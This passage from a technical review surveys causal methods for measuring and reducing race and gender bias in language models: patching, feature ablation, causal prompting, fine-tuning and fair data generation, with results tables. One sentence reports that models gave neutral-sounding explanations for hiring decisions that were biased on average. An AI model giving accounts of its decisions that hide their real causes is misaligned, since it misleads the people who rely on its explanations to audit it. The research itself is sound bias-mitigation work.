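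The edit also worked when the only cue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so a gap between the two groups might not be due to race. But an edit using a direction learned from unrelated texts about race reduced the gap, which is good evidence that race was at least part of the cause.

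This experiment shows that information along these directions is necessary for most of the gap. It doesn't show where in the network the gap arises, because the edit changes many layers at once. The edit also changes every decision in the same way, whether or not race is relevant to that decision.

### Keeping the knowledge while removing the stereotype

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that alignment, the post-training meant to make a model behave well, can increase implicit bias by making the model less able to recognize race. A model that can't recognize race may have trouble detecting its own stereotyping. It would be safer to remove the stereotype while preserving the model's ability to recognize race.

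Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B. The model assigned a race or gender to each of 400 names, which tests knowledge, and to each of 41 professions, which tests stereotypes. It also assigned each profession a level of education. The researchers then set 100 sparse features per layer to zero, chosen either by attribution (an estimate of how much each feature affects the answer) or by correlation (how closely each feature's activity follows the group). The table shows how the results changed.

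| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias about professions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race and names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race and professions, by correlation | −14.5% | Little improvement |

The study measures race and gender bias as the distance from an equal split within each profession, and education bias as the distance from the real distribution among US workers. Removing features chosen by attribution made the education bias 75.5% worse, because the model began to output "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Removing features chosen by correlation reduced the education bias by 30.7%.

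Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and legitimate recognition use independent mechanisms. The race result partly supports this, since about a third of the bias went away with little loss in performance. The gender result is weaker evidence because about 94% of the bias remained and most professions didn't change at all. The features that cause the remaining bias could still be the ones the model needs to recognize names. The race result is also an average across jobs, and the bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

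### Reasoning step by step

Asking a model to explain its decision doesn't reliably reveal these causes. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that were biased on average. Reasoning before the answer might still reduce the bias. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, using five open models and four sets of questions about gender. Each question lacked the information needed to answer it, so the right choice was always some version of "cannot be determined".

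Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of right answers in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. For Llama-8B on the BBQ questions, the share rose from 43% to 76%. For QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, it fell from 85% to 68% on questions about socioeconomic status.

In three Qwen models, including QwQ, certain clusters of attention heads focused more on whichever option the model was about to choose, the stereotyped one or its opposite. Reasoning made this attention more balanced. Pearman and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to predict the model's answer from its activations. The probes usually succeeded with or without reasoning, even in layers where attention showed little bias. The researchers take this as evidence that gender bias remains embedded in the model and that reasoning changes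 it only superficially.

The probes don't establish this. They predict which answer the model will give, but a network about to give any answer, biased or not, has to represent it somewhere. The attention scores are observational too, so an earlier layer may influence both the attention and the answer. Patching in the clusters' states from a run that ended in "cannot be determined" would test whether the clusters affect the answer.

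### "Us versus them"

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines edges, the connections between components. The prompts assign the model an identity and then refer to a group as "we" or "they", as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The bias score is the probability of pleasant next words minus the probability of unpleasant ones. When four models wrote longer continuations, those about "we" were more positive than those about "they" for every model.

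GPT-2 Large alone has 810,703 edges, so testing every edge would take too long. The researchers instead estimated each edge's effect with edge attribution patching. This method takes the difference between an edge's states in two runs and multiplies it by how steeply the bias score changes with that state. They then patched the edges with the highest estimates.

They call the bias localized because a few edges account for most of the estimated effect. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 8B, removing the top 5% of edges reduced the attribution score by at least 90%. Patching the same share of edges reduced the bias score itself much less, by 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama-3 8B. The top 30 edges, a tiny part of any of these networks, are clearly not the whole mechanism either. With only those edges intact, the score on "we" prompts differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%.

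The important edges are "unstable" in that they can change with more training. When the researchers trained the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 most important edges for "we" prompts, but Llama-2 7B kept only 2%. A repair aimed at particular edges in Llama-2 could therefore miss the important ones after an unrelated update. Some of this change may be noise in the rankings, which comparing rankings from two halves of the prompts would reveal.

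Patching the edges also damaged the models' general abilities, which is the evidence for the term "entangled". The table shows the percentage fall in the bias score and in HellaSwag accuracy after patching 1% of edges. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Bias, top edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
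| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

The top edges matter more for the bias than random ones. But patching random edges lowered HellaSwag scores about as much, so the damage seems to come from patching so many edges at once rather than from a special link between bias and language ability. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall in bias may also come from this general damage.

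### From a component to a cause

Patching puts a network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, with part of it processing "man" and the rest processing "nurse". Its output may then depend on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's answer through such a dormant pathway. When this happens, the experiment shows how to control the model but not what causes its usual behavior.

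Quirke tested whether a component that seems to have a particular job can do that job in another prompt. The tests used arithmetic, comparisons, dates and times, not social bias. One attention head in a Qwen model looked like a good candidate for adding times. Ablating it with four others damaged the answers, restoring its original state repaired 82% of the damage, and its activations contained readable information about the task. To test transfer, Quirke moved the head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

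None of the heads that Quirke put through the transfer test passed it cleanly. The tests didn't cover every combination of model and task, and they can't rule out that other parts of the network carry the instruction. But the same control would be easy to add to a study of bias. After moving a state from "The man said that" into "The nurse said that", a researcher could repeat the test with a state from "The secretary said that". If "he" becomes as likely as it did with the first state, the component isn't carrying gender.

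Results on bias itself are mixed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two small models. It cut the bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. They derived their own directions from invented texts, and these still worked on real résumés, which is a fairly demanding test of transfer.

A component may also affect a bias only because it affects the model's behavior in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks unrelated to social bias, including addition and science questions. For each task, they found a circuit, a small set of components that seems responsible for the behavior. They then compared the damage to each task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits.

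| Circuit made of | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | Share of one example's circuit that recurs across the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 78% to 89% |
| Individual neurons | 26.8 to 29.4 points | about 4% |

The ranges cover two methods of choosing the components. Circuits of heads and blocks are stable from one example to the next, but ablating the addition circuit harms performance on the science questions almost as much as ablating the science circuit does. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task but rarely recur across examples. The choice of method also greatly affects which components are found. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks (0.56).

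Prama and colleagues compared a bias circuit with random components, but this doesn't rule this problem out, because random components are less likely to be ones that every task needs. A stricter control would be to patch the edges that matter most for an unrelated task such as addition. If the bias falls by the same amount, the circuit isn't specific to the bias.

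## Reducing bias through prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who knows the cause of a bias can choose a repair that acts on it. The table lists four causes, with repairs for each and the evidence that would justify choosing them.

| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a group cue directly | Changing only the cue changes the output, even with the mediators fixed | Ask the question without the cue, or edit the activations that carry it |
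| The model uses a proxy, such as an address | The gap shrinks when both groups have the same address | Replace the proxy with the relevant fact, such as travel time |
| The corpus links a group to a role | Editing the documents and repeating the training weakens the bias | Train further on text with the groups swapped, or steer generation toward chosen population figures |
| A stage of post-training added the bias | The same prompts show the bias after the stage but not before it | Edit that stage's examples and repeat the stage |

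A repair can also reduce bias without changing its cause. An instruction in the prompt may offset an association that the model learned from the corpus, which helps people who can't retrain the model. But the association is still in the weights, so the bias can return when somebody leaves out the instruction.

### Asking the question without the gender

*Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang et al., 2024) derives its prompts from a causal graph. The graph starts from an imaginary corpus with no history of discrimination, in which gender and occupation are unrelated. The real corpus is a selection from this one that includes male drivers more often than female drivers, so gender and occupation become correlated. Gender can then affect the model's answer in two ways, through text that mentions gender and through supposedly neutral facts about drivers, whom the model already links with men.

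They treat the prompt as a second selection that can cancel the first. If a corpus has 80 male drivers and 20 female ones, keeping a quarter of the men restores the balance. Their example is a sentence in which a driver gives a teacher a ride "but she had an accident on the way". The model has to say who "she" is, and there are three ways to help it:

- Ask first whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident, then include the model's answer in the real question.
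- Tell the model to assume that men and women are equally common in both jobs.
- Tell the model not to use gender information.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the answer will be independent of gender if prompts fully achieve all three aims. The proof has a gap because it shows only that each route on its own carries no information about gender. Two routes together can still reveal it, just as you need to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match. In practice, this gap matters less than how well the prompts work.

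The researchers tested a combination of the first two on the harder WinoBias sentences, which require world knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Plain prompt, pronoun against stereotype | Plain prompt, pronoun fits stereotype | Combined prompt, against | Combined prompt, fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.0 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 72.7 | 84.7 |
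| Claude 2 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 96.7 |

The gap shrank in all four models. In Claude 2, though, most of the change came from worse answers when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, and average accuracy fell by about five points. This is probably because the first question is identical for the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence, so a model that repeats its first answer will give the same answer for both versions, whether or not it is right.

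In a separate test on GPT-4, this first question accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. The gap was 18.9 points with a plain prompt, 18.3 when the prompt only told GPT-4 to assume equal numbers of men and women, 4.8 with the gender-free question alone, and 2.2 with both.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on BBQ by replacing the descriptions of people with "Person X" and "Person Y" in the first question, then telling the model not to use the social category. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.6% on questions about socioeconomic status and from 72.3% to 88.7% on questions about physical appearance. The main alternative, putting eight worked examples in the prompt, gave 87.2% and 82.1%. The right answer was always one of the two people, so this test doesn't measure whether the prompts stop a model from guessing when evidence is missing.

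### Front-door adjustment

Other researchers base their prompts on front-door adjustment, a method for estimating a causal effect when an unrecorded variable influences both the cause and the outcome. It requires a recorded mediator, and the cause must affect the outcome only through that mediator.

Suppose two websites use the same story-writing model, and an auditor has a log of the stories that doesn't record which website each came from. One website gets more prompts about women, and its hidden instructions ask for modest salaries. The website is a hidden common cause of the character's sex and salary. Suppose also that sex affects salary only by changing the character's job, that the website doesn't directly affect the job, and that half the prompts are about men.

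| Character | Full-time | High salary if full-time | High salary if part-time | High salary overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 84% | 34% | 74% |
| Women | 40% | 66% | 16% | 36% |

The 38-point gap mixes the effect of sex with the effect of the website. Let X be the character's sex, R the job and A the salary. The front-door formula is

P(A | do(X = x)) = Σ over r of P(r | x) × [Σ over x′ of P(A | r, x′) × P(x′)]

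The part in brackets gives the effect of the job. Because the website is linked to the job only through sex, comparing jobs within each sex and then averaging removes the website's influence. The rate of high salaries is 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 66% = 75% for full-time work, and 25% for part-time work by the same calculation. The outer sum gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% for men and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45% for women. Sex therefore accounts for 20 points of the gap, and the websites account for the other 18.

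The formula is valid under three conditions. The mediator must carry the whole effect of X on A, no hidden cause may link X to the mediator, and any hidden cause that links the mediator to A must act through X. We can't confirm the first condition from the log. If the websites made no difference and the model gave men a high salary 18 points more often in each kind of job, the log would look the same and the formula would still give 20 points, but the true effect would be 38.

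### Sampled reasoning as the mediator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, apply the formula to language models. X is the prompt, A is the answer, and the mediator is the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The hidden common cause is supposed to be bias that the model absorbed in training. The method works like this:

1. The model writes 40 chains of reasoning about the question.
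2. A smaller network converts each chain into a list of numbers, and a program sorts the chains into eight clusters. The chain nearest the center represents its cluster. The cluster's share of the 40 chains estimates P(r | x).
3. For each representative chain, the program finds training questions with similar but mistaken reasoning. It adds them to the prompt along with corrected reasoning.
4. The model improves the chain and answers the question, ten times per cluster. The shares of each answer stand in for the part of the formula in brackets.
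5. The program weights each cluster's answers by the cluster's share, adds them up and picks the answer with the highest total.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, question answering and language understanding. With the method, Llama 3 8B solved 88.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, compared with 82.4% for a majority vote over 40 chains. On fact-checking questions rewritten to mislead a model that relies on superficial wording, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.3%. None of the tests measured social bias. The program skips the adjustment when the first answers mostly agree. The main results use the agreement threshold that worked best on each dataset, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

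*Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to social bias. In one example, a retiree and a high schooler discuss risky behavior, and the question is which of them is a risk-taker. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but six of the model's first ten answers named the high schooler. The program formed three clusters and prompted the model for five new answers from each.

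| Representative reasoning | Weight | New answers of "can't answer" | New answers of "the high schooler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no direct evidence | 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Young people take more risks | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Age proves nothing, but the answer is the retiree | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The full test used about 200 BBQ questions in each of 11 categories. Accuracy was higher than with a plain question in 38 of the 44 model-category combinations, equal in two, and lower in four. Age was among the categories with the largest gains. The table shows accuracy in percent.

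| Model | Plain question | Reason step by step | Asked to avoid bias | Causal prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 63.0 | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 83.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 99.0 |

These are large improvements, and simply asking the model to avoid bias is clearly less reliable. The reported bias scores add little information beyond the accuracy figures. For questions without enough information to answer, the score is multiplied by the error rate, so it must approach zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

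On StereoSet, all four models already chose the stereotyped option less than half the time with a plain prompt (24% to 42%). Causal prompting made stereotyped choices more common in all eight comparisons, which counts as an improvement because it moved the score closer to 50%.

### What the front-door formula contributes

The success of these prompts doesn't show that front-door adjustment is the reason. The formula corrects for a hidden common cause of the prompt and the answer, but when a tester chooses the prompt, there isn't one. The training corpus affects the answer through the weights, which are the same for every prompt. If the word "retiree" triggers a stereotype, this is a real effect of the prompt, even though the model learned it from a correlation. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) extends the method to questions that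 draw on outside knowledge, and it treats the query as a constant, which can't be confounded with anything.

The formula also measures an effect without removing it. In the example with two websites, it adjusts for the websites' influence and leaves the 20 points that the model causes. Likewise, if the word "high schooler" leads a model to write stereotyped reasoning that leads to a stereotyped answer, front-door adjustment would keep that whole effect.

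In Yang and colleagues' example, the corrected examples in step 3 seem to account for the result. The second chain concludes that the high schooler is the risk-taker, yet three of the five answers based on it were "can't answer". If the program had held the reasoning fixed, the answers should have matched the chain's conclusion. The weights didn't matter here either, since counting the clusters equally gives the same final answer. A fairer test of the causal theory would give a simpler method the same corrected examples and number of attempts.

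The assumption that the written reasoning carries the prompt's whole effect is also doubtful. To argue that a hidden cause exists, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which answers didn't follow from the written reasoning. That research also suggests that part of the prompt's effect bypasses the reasoning, which would break the first condition. Karvonen and Marks saw models give neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions, but this doesn't quite refute the assumption, because a model could express bias in neutral words by mentioning a weakness in one group's résumés and overlooking it in another's. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden causes may affect the reasoning, and leave them out to keep the graph simple.

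An auditor could test the assumption by pasting identical reasoning into two prompts that differ only in the group cue. If the answers still differ, the cue must affect them by a path that bypasses the reasoning. Neither study reports this test. It would also be worth running before the method is applied to other tasks, such as questions about tables, where *Causality Meets the Table* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses it.

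### Training a model to ignore group cues

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the repair doesn't depend on an instruction in every prompt. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), most existing methods at the time fine-tuned a model on a balanced corpus with an extra loss for bias. A simple version is

total loss = task loss + λ × (change in the output when the group cue changes)

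where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller change.

Causal-Debias (2023) tried to stop bias from returning when a developer fine-tunes a model for a particular task. According to the survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), it combines debiasing and fine-tuning through causal interventions and invariant risk minimization. Invariant risk minimization divides the training data into environments and looks for features that predict equally well in all of them.

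For example, suppose a model has to guess whether somebody is a nurse or a mechanic. In ordinary text the pronoun points to the right job 80% of the time, and in text with the genders swapped only 20%. The person's tools point to the right job 70% of the time in both. If nine tenths of the training text is ordinary, the pronoun is right 74% of the time overall, so ordinary training favors it over the tools. Invariant risk minimization favors the tools. Its usual objective is to minimize

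Σ over environments e of [loss in e + λ × (slope of the loss in e)²]

The slope measures how much the loss in that environment would change if the model's output were scaled up or down. It is zero in every environment only when the same rule fits best in all of them. The penalty can't remove a cue that the environments don't vary, so if they differ only in swapped pronouns, the model could still rely on first names.

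Madhavan and colleagues (2023) applied a causal objective to individual tokens to make generated text less toxic. They estimated a token's effect by replacing it with other words and measuring the change in toxicity. The name of a minority group may appear in many abusive posts, but if replacing it leaves a post just as abusive, the name isn't the cause. Training on these estimates should therefore discourage abuse without discouraging mentions of the group.

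Researchers working with large models have since moved toward methods that need no training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, argue that fine-tuning takes too much time and computing power, and that rewriting prompts makes long conversations more expensive. They instead fix the values of selected neurons near the output. Their objection to fine-tuning is weaker for developers, who post-train their models anyway. *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) still uses invariance, but to find examples in which the model relies on features that don't predict consistently. It then uses the prompt to describe the pattern of bias to the model, without changing the weights.

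An earlier comparison also gave some reason to avoid retraining. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. Self-Debias, which involves no training, was generally the strongest. Debiasing also tended to make models worse at predicting text. The survey predates both 2023 methods, so we can't tell from it whether a causal objective avoids this problem.

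### Checking a repair

The first check is to test the repair on prompts that weren't used to design it, including new wordings, and on other models. In Yang and colleagues' test, asking for an answer without age bias raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 28 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 5.5. Thresholds and other settings also have to be chosen using data separate from the test data, or the repair will look better than it is.

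The auditor should then test other groups, and test each association in both directions. Lin and colleagues define a target for each direction. First, changing the group in a prompt should leave the output's distribution about the same. Second, a word such as "doctor" shouldn't lead the model to favor one group when it predicts who the person is. A model could meet the first target by describing male and female nurses identically, but fail the second by making nearly every nurse a woman. The second target assumes an equal split is right, which depends on the task. The auditor should also use more than one measure of the same bias, because different measures can give different results, as Jeoung and Diesner found.

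The auditor should check accuracy separately for each group and each kind of question. An overall average would hide that Claude 2 got worse on sentences that fit the stereotype. In question answering, the auditor should also count how often the model declines to answer when the text contains the answer, because a model that always declines can look perfectly fair. Yang and colleagues raise this problem, but they report a single accuracy figure combining questions with and without enough information.

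Finally, the bias may have moved to another path. In the example with a 30-point salary gap, suppose a developer trains the model to ignore sex when it sets a salary, and the direct effect falls from 10 points to zero. If the retrained model also gives women fewer full-time jobs, the effect through employment could rise from 12 points to 22. A paired test with the same job written into both prompts would show no gap, but a test that swaps the sex and lets the model choose the job would show a 22-point gap, the same as before retraining.

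## Removing chosen causal paths during generation

One way to stop a bias from moving to another path is to choose the facts of a story before the language model writes it. A statistical program can draw the character's education, job and salary from data that no longer contain the unwanted effects, and the model then only has to put these facts into words. The user still has to decide which differences between groups should remain.

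Making the group averages equal is often the wrong choice. Suppose the women in a set of stories have less education than the men, and the user wants to keep that difference. If education raises pay, average salaries can be equal only if women earn more than men with the same education.

General instructions to be fair can also make models overlook real differences between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models of 2024, and in nearly every case the models became worse at recognizing such differences. Once told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Models may be able to recognize more differences than these answers suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,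 2026) first asked models whether a group difference was relevant and then asked for a decision, which gave the best scores in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

Matching the real population would repeat its disparities, such as the 11.2-point gap between women's and men's rates of low earnings in the American Community Survey. Language models also don't reliably match such figures on their own. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) scored models against ten sources of US statistics, where 0 is no better than a simple guess and 100 is indistinguishable from the real figures. When asked for probabilities, the best models averaged 41 on questions with one condition, such as marijuana use by age, and 33 on questions with two to five conditions.

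### From a request to a story

Causally Fair Generation (CFG), the method that Okanović and colleagues propose, takes the facts from population data and lets the user remove chosen effects first. In their example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment status and annual salary. Sex shouldn't affect employment or salary directly, but differences that come through education may stay. CFG handles the request as follows:

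1. A classifier checks whether the request raises a fairness concern. If it does, a language model lists the variables, here sex and age as given facts, and education, employment and salary as requested ones.
2. A program estimates from the American Community Survey how education, employment and salary occur together among people of each sex and age.
3. CFG takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one.
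4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and names any variables that count as a business necessity.
5. The program adapts the survey data to remove the chosen effects.
6. It draws one complete record for a 40-year-old woman from the adapted data.
7. The language model receives the record as fixed facts and writes the story. If a fact is missing or wrong, CFG asks again.

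### Permitted and removed paths

An exemption for education covers every path that passes through it. The table lists all the directed paths from sex in the analyst's graph.

| Outcome | Path | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Education | sex → education | Kept |
| Employment | sex → employment | Removed |
| Employment | sex → education → employment | Kept |
| Salary | sex → salary | Removed |
| Salary | sex → employment → salary | Removed |
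| Salary | sex → education → salary | Kept |
| Salary | sex → education → employment → salary | Kept |

Removing the direct effect of sex on employment also removes the path sex → employment → salary, because the path begins with that effect. Whether to remove the spurious effect through age is a separate choice.

If the user permits a variable, they should also permit any of its direct causes that sex affects. In symbols, a permitted set B should satisfy

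pa(V) ∩ De(X) ⊆ B for every V in B

where pa(V) means the direct causes of V, and De(X) means everything that X affects. Education alone meets this condition because its only causes are sex and age. Employment alone doesn't, because education affects employment.

Suppose the analyst allows sex to affect salary only through employment. The path sex → education → employment → salary stays, but sex → education → salary must be removed. Calculating a woman's salary then requires her actual education, for its effect on her job, and the education she would have had as a man, for its effect on her pay. The survey records only one of these for each person, so it can't show how they are related. CFG accepts such choices, but must then assume something about that relationship.

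### Adapting the data by rank

The program for adapting the data comes from Plečko and Meinshausen's *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019). It gives each woman the value that a man of the same rank would have. For example, a woman who earns more than 60% of comparable women gets the salary of a man who earns more than 60% of comparable men.

These invented figures describe 40-year-olds with a bachelor's degree.

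| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who work part-time | 40% | 20% |
| Part-time salary that exceeds 60% of the group | $24,000 | $26,000 |
| Full-time salary that exceeds 60% of the group | $50,000 | $56,000 |

The program leaves education unchanged because the analyst permitted the path through it, and then adapts employment. All part-time women are tied in rank, so the program chooses among them at random, keeping each one part-time with probability 20/40 and making the others full-time. Women who work full-time stay full-time. The share of women working part-time falls from 40% to 20%, which equals the men's share.

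The program changes salary last. A woman who works full-time goes from $50,000 to $56,000. A woman who worked part-time for $24,000 goes to $26,000 if she stayed part-time, or to $56,000 if the program made her full-time.

The method assumes that a woman would have kept her rank if she had been a man. Nobody can test this assumption, which corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 in Silva's example about test scores. Plečko and Meinshausen show that the adapted groups still match if it is false, though statements about individuals may then be wrong. Matching groups are usually enough when the applicants are invented, because the program isn't estimating what any real woman would earn as a man. The assumption matters more when the user's choices break the condition on permitted variables, because the group results then depend on it too.

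The choice of reference group also affects the content of the stories. In this example, men are the reference group, so women get men's jobs and salaries. Making women the reference group would close the gap just as well, but the stories would contain more part-time work and lower pay.

### Full removal, forward and in reverse

Okanović and colleagues prove a theorem for users who remove every directed path from sex, including those through education. Let x be the sex, z the age, and y the rest of the record. With men as the reference group,

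P_adapted(y | x, z) = P_real(y | men, z)

for every x, z and y. In words, a 40-year-old woman's record comes from the same distribution as a 40-year-old man's. This follows because the adaptation puts "man" into every equation that used the person's sex.

The guarantee holds only among people of the same age. If the analyst asks for younger women and older men, average salaries can still differ. The theorem also doesn't cover the applicant example, where education is kept. It applies to the adapted data, not to the text a model writes from them.

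A user can also ask the question in reverse, by supplying an applicant's age, education, employment and salary and requesting the sex. For this kind of request the theorem gives

P_adapted(x | z, y) = P_real(x | z)

so the answer depends on age alone. Suppose half of 40-year-olds are women, and 20% of the men but only 10% of the women earn at least $100,000. Women are then a third of the real high earners, and a model that matched reality would make a third of such applicants women. In the adapted data, 20% of both sexes earn that much, so the share is half. If the analyst keeps the paths through education, the guess can use age and education, but still not employment or salary.

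CFG adapts the data before looking up people with the given salary, so the result is a prediction and doesn't treat salary as a cause of sex.

Mixed requests are harder to handle. If a user gives a real woman's sex, age and education and asks only for her salary, her education may already reflect an effect of sex that the user wants to remove. CFG can either treat her education as coming from the adapted population, which may be false, or overwrite it. Overwriting makes sense for a fictional character but not for a real job applicant.

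### How well the stories matched

The experiments used the three US surveys from Plečko's study and Census-Synth, a synthetic population whose equations are known. Each dataset had 8,192 records. Four language models wrote the stories, and Qwen3.8-27B extracted the values from them.

The first test removed no causal paths and measured how closely the stories reproduced the disparities in the data. It compared CFG with a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt that included the relevant population percentages. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the total gap between groups (TV) for the final outcome in each dataset.

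| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Percentages in prompt | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

The models invented the whole person in these stories. In a smaller test closer to the applicant example, where the prompt supplied the protected attribute and background variables, CFG's average error was 1.59 points, compared with 9.18 to 9.96 for the other methods. For reverse requests, CFG's error for the final outcome was 1.66 to 1.80 points, compared with 6.31 to 60.89 for the other methods.

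### How much of the disparity disappeared

When the researchers removed all three kinds of effect and allowed no exceptions, the 95% interval for TV included zero in all 20 comparisons they highlight (five outcomes and four models). Across the final outcomes in the forward requests, the average gap fell from 6.56 points to 0.54. The direct, indirect and spurious effects were each 0.40 points or less on average, so the total isn't small because large effects cancel out.

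These intervals leave room for small gaps. With about 4,000 stories per group and an outcome that occurs half the time, the interval would extend roughly 2 points either way. Each experiment used a single random seed, so the intervals don't capture variation between runs. The researchers also didn't compare CFG's removal with another debiasing method, such as asking the model to avoid gender bias.

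Removing only one kind of effect worked less completely. When only the direct effect was selected, that effect fell from an average of 6.82 points to 1.32 for the final outcomes. Across all the forward tests without exceptions, the selected effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the other seven, it was at most 0.76 points before removal.

The researchers then allowed education to affect salary in Census-Synth and removed every other influence on it. The gap between men and women in how often they earned less than $50,000 fell from 9.27 points to 4.15, or 4.06 for reverse requests. Some gap should remain because the user asked to keep education's effect, so an auditor who expected equal averages would wrongly report a failure.

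It's less clear that education explains all of the remaining gap. In another test, the researchers permitted education and removed only the other indirect effects on salary. Census-Synth includes the path sex → employment → salary, so the indirect effect should have fallen, but it rose from 6.96 points to 7.26. (It did fall to 6.33 for reverse requests.) Okanović and colleagues regard this as consistent with the exemption for education, but they acknowledge that their measure can't separate permitted effects from ones that CFG failed to remove. Because Census-Synth's equations are known, one could calculate the gap that education alone should leave and compare it with the results.

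### The cost of cutting more paths

Removing more paths can make generated data less useful. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, measured this loss for tabular data. They used a method from *DECAF* (2021), which cuts arrows in the causal graph while the generator fills in each row. They trained a classifier on each generated dataset, then used it to predict which real people had high incomes. The table shows the results for one of their ten generators, TabPFN, on a standard income dataset. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier predicted a high income. AUC measures how well the classifier ranked people by income, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

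| Paths cut | Gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 0.846 |
| Direct only | 20.0 | 0.842 |
| All except those through permitted variables | 8.1 | 0.655 |
| All | 5.6 | 0.489 |

Cutting only the direct arrow did not reduce the gap, and cutting every path made the classifier useless. In a larger study, Golob and colleagues scrambled the outcomes in TabPFN's tables until the classifier lost as much accuracy as it did from cutting every path. This random scrambling reduced the gap 98% as much as the causal method did. A small gap can therefore mean that the data no longer contain much useful information about anyone.

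Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the real incomes used for scoring still contain the effects that the method removed, but the size of the loss also depends on how the path is cut. DECAF replaces a cause with a random value, so cutting education → income would make education irrelevant to everybody's income. CFG changes the women's values and leaves the effect of education on salary in place, which should preserve more information. The CFG experiments didn't test how useful the stories were for a later task, so this advantage is still theoretical.

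### What the user has to supply

CFG needs data on the right population. The surveys in the experiments cover the United States, so an analyst in another country would need a different source, and some groups may have no good source. If the survey leaves out the poorest applicants, the stories will leave them out too.

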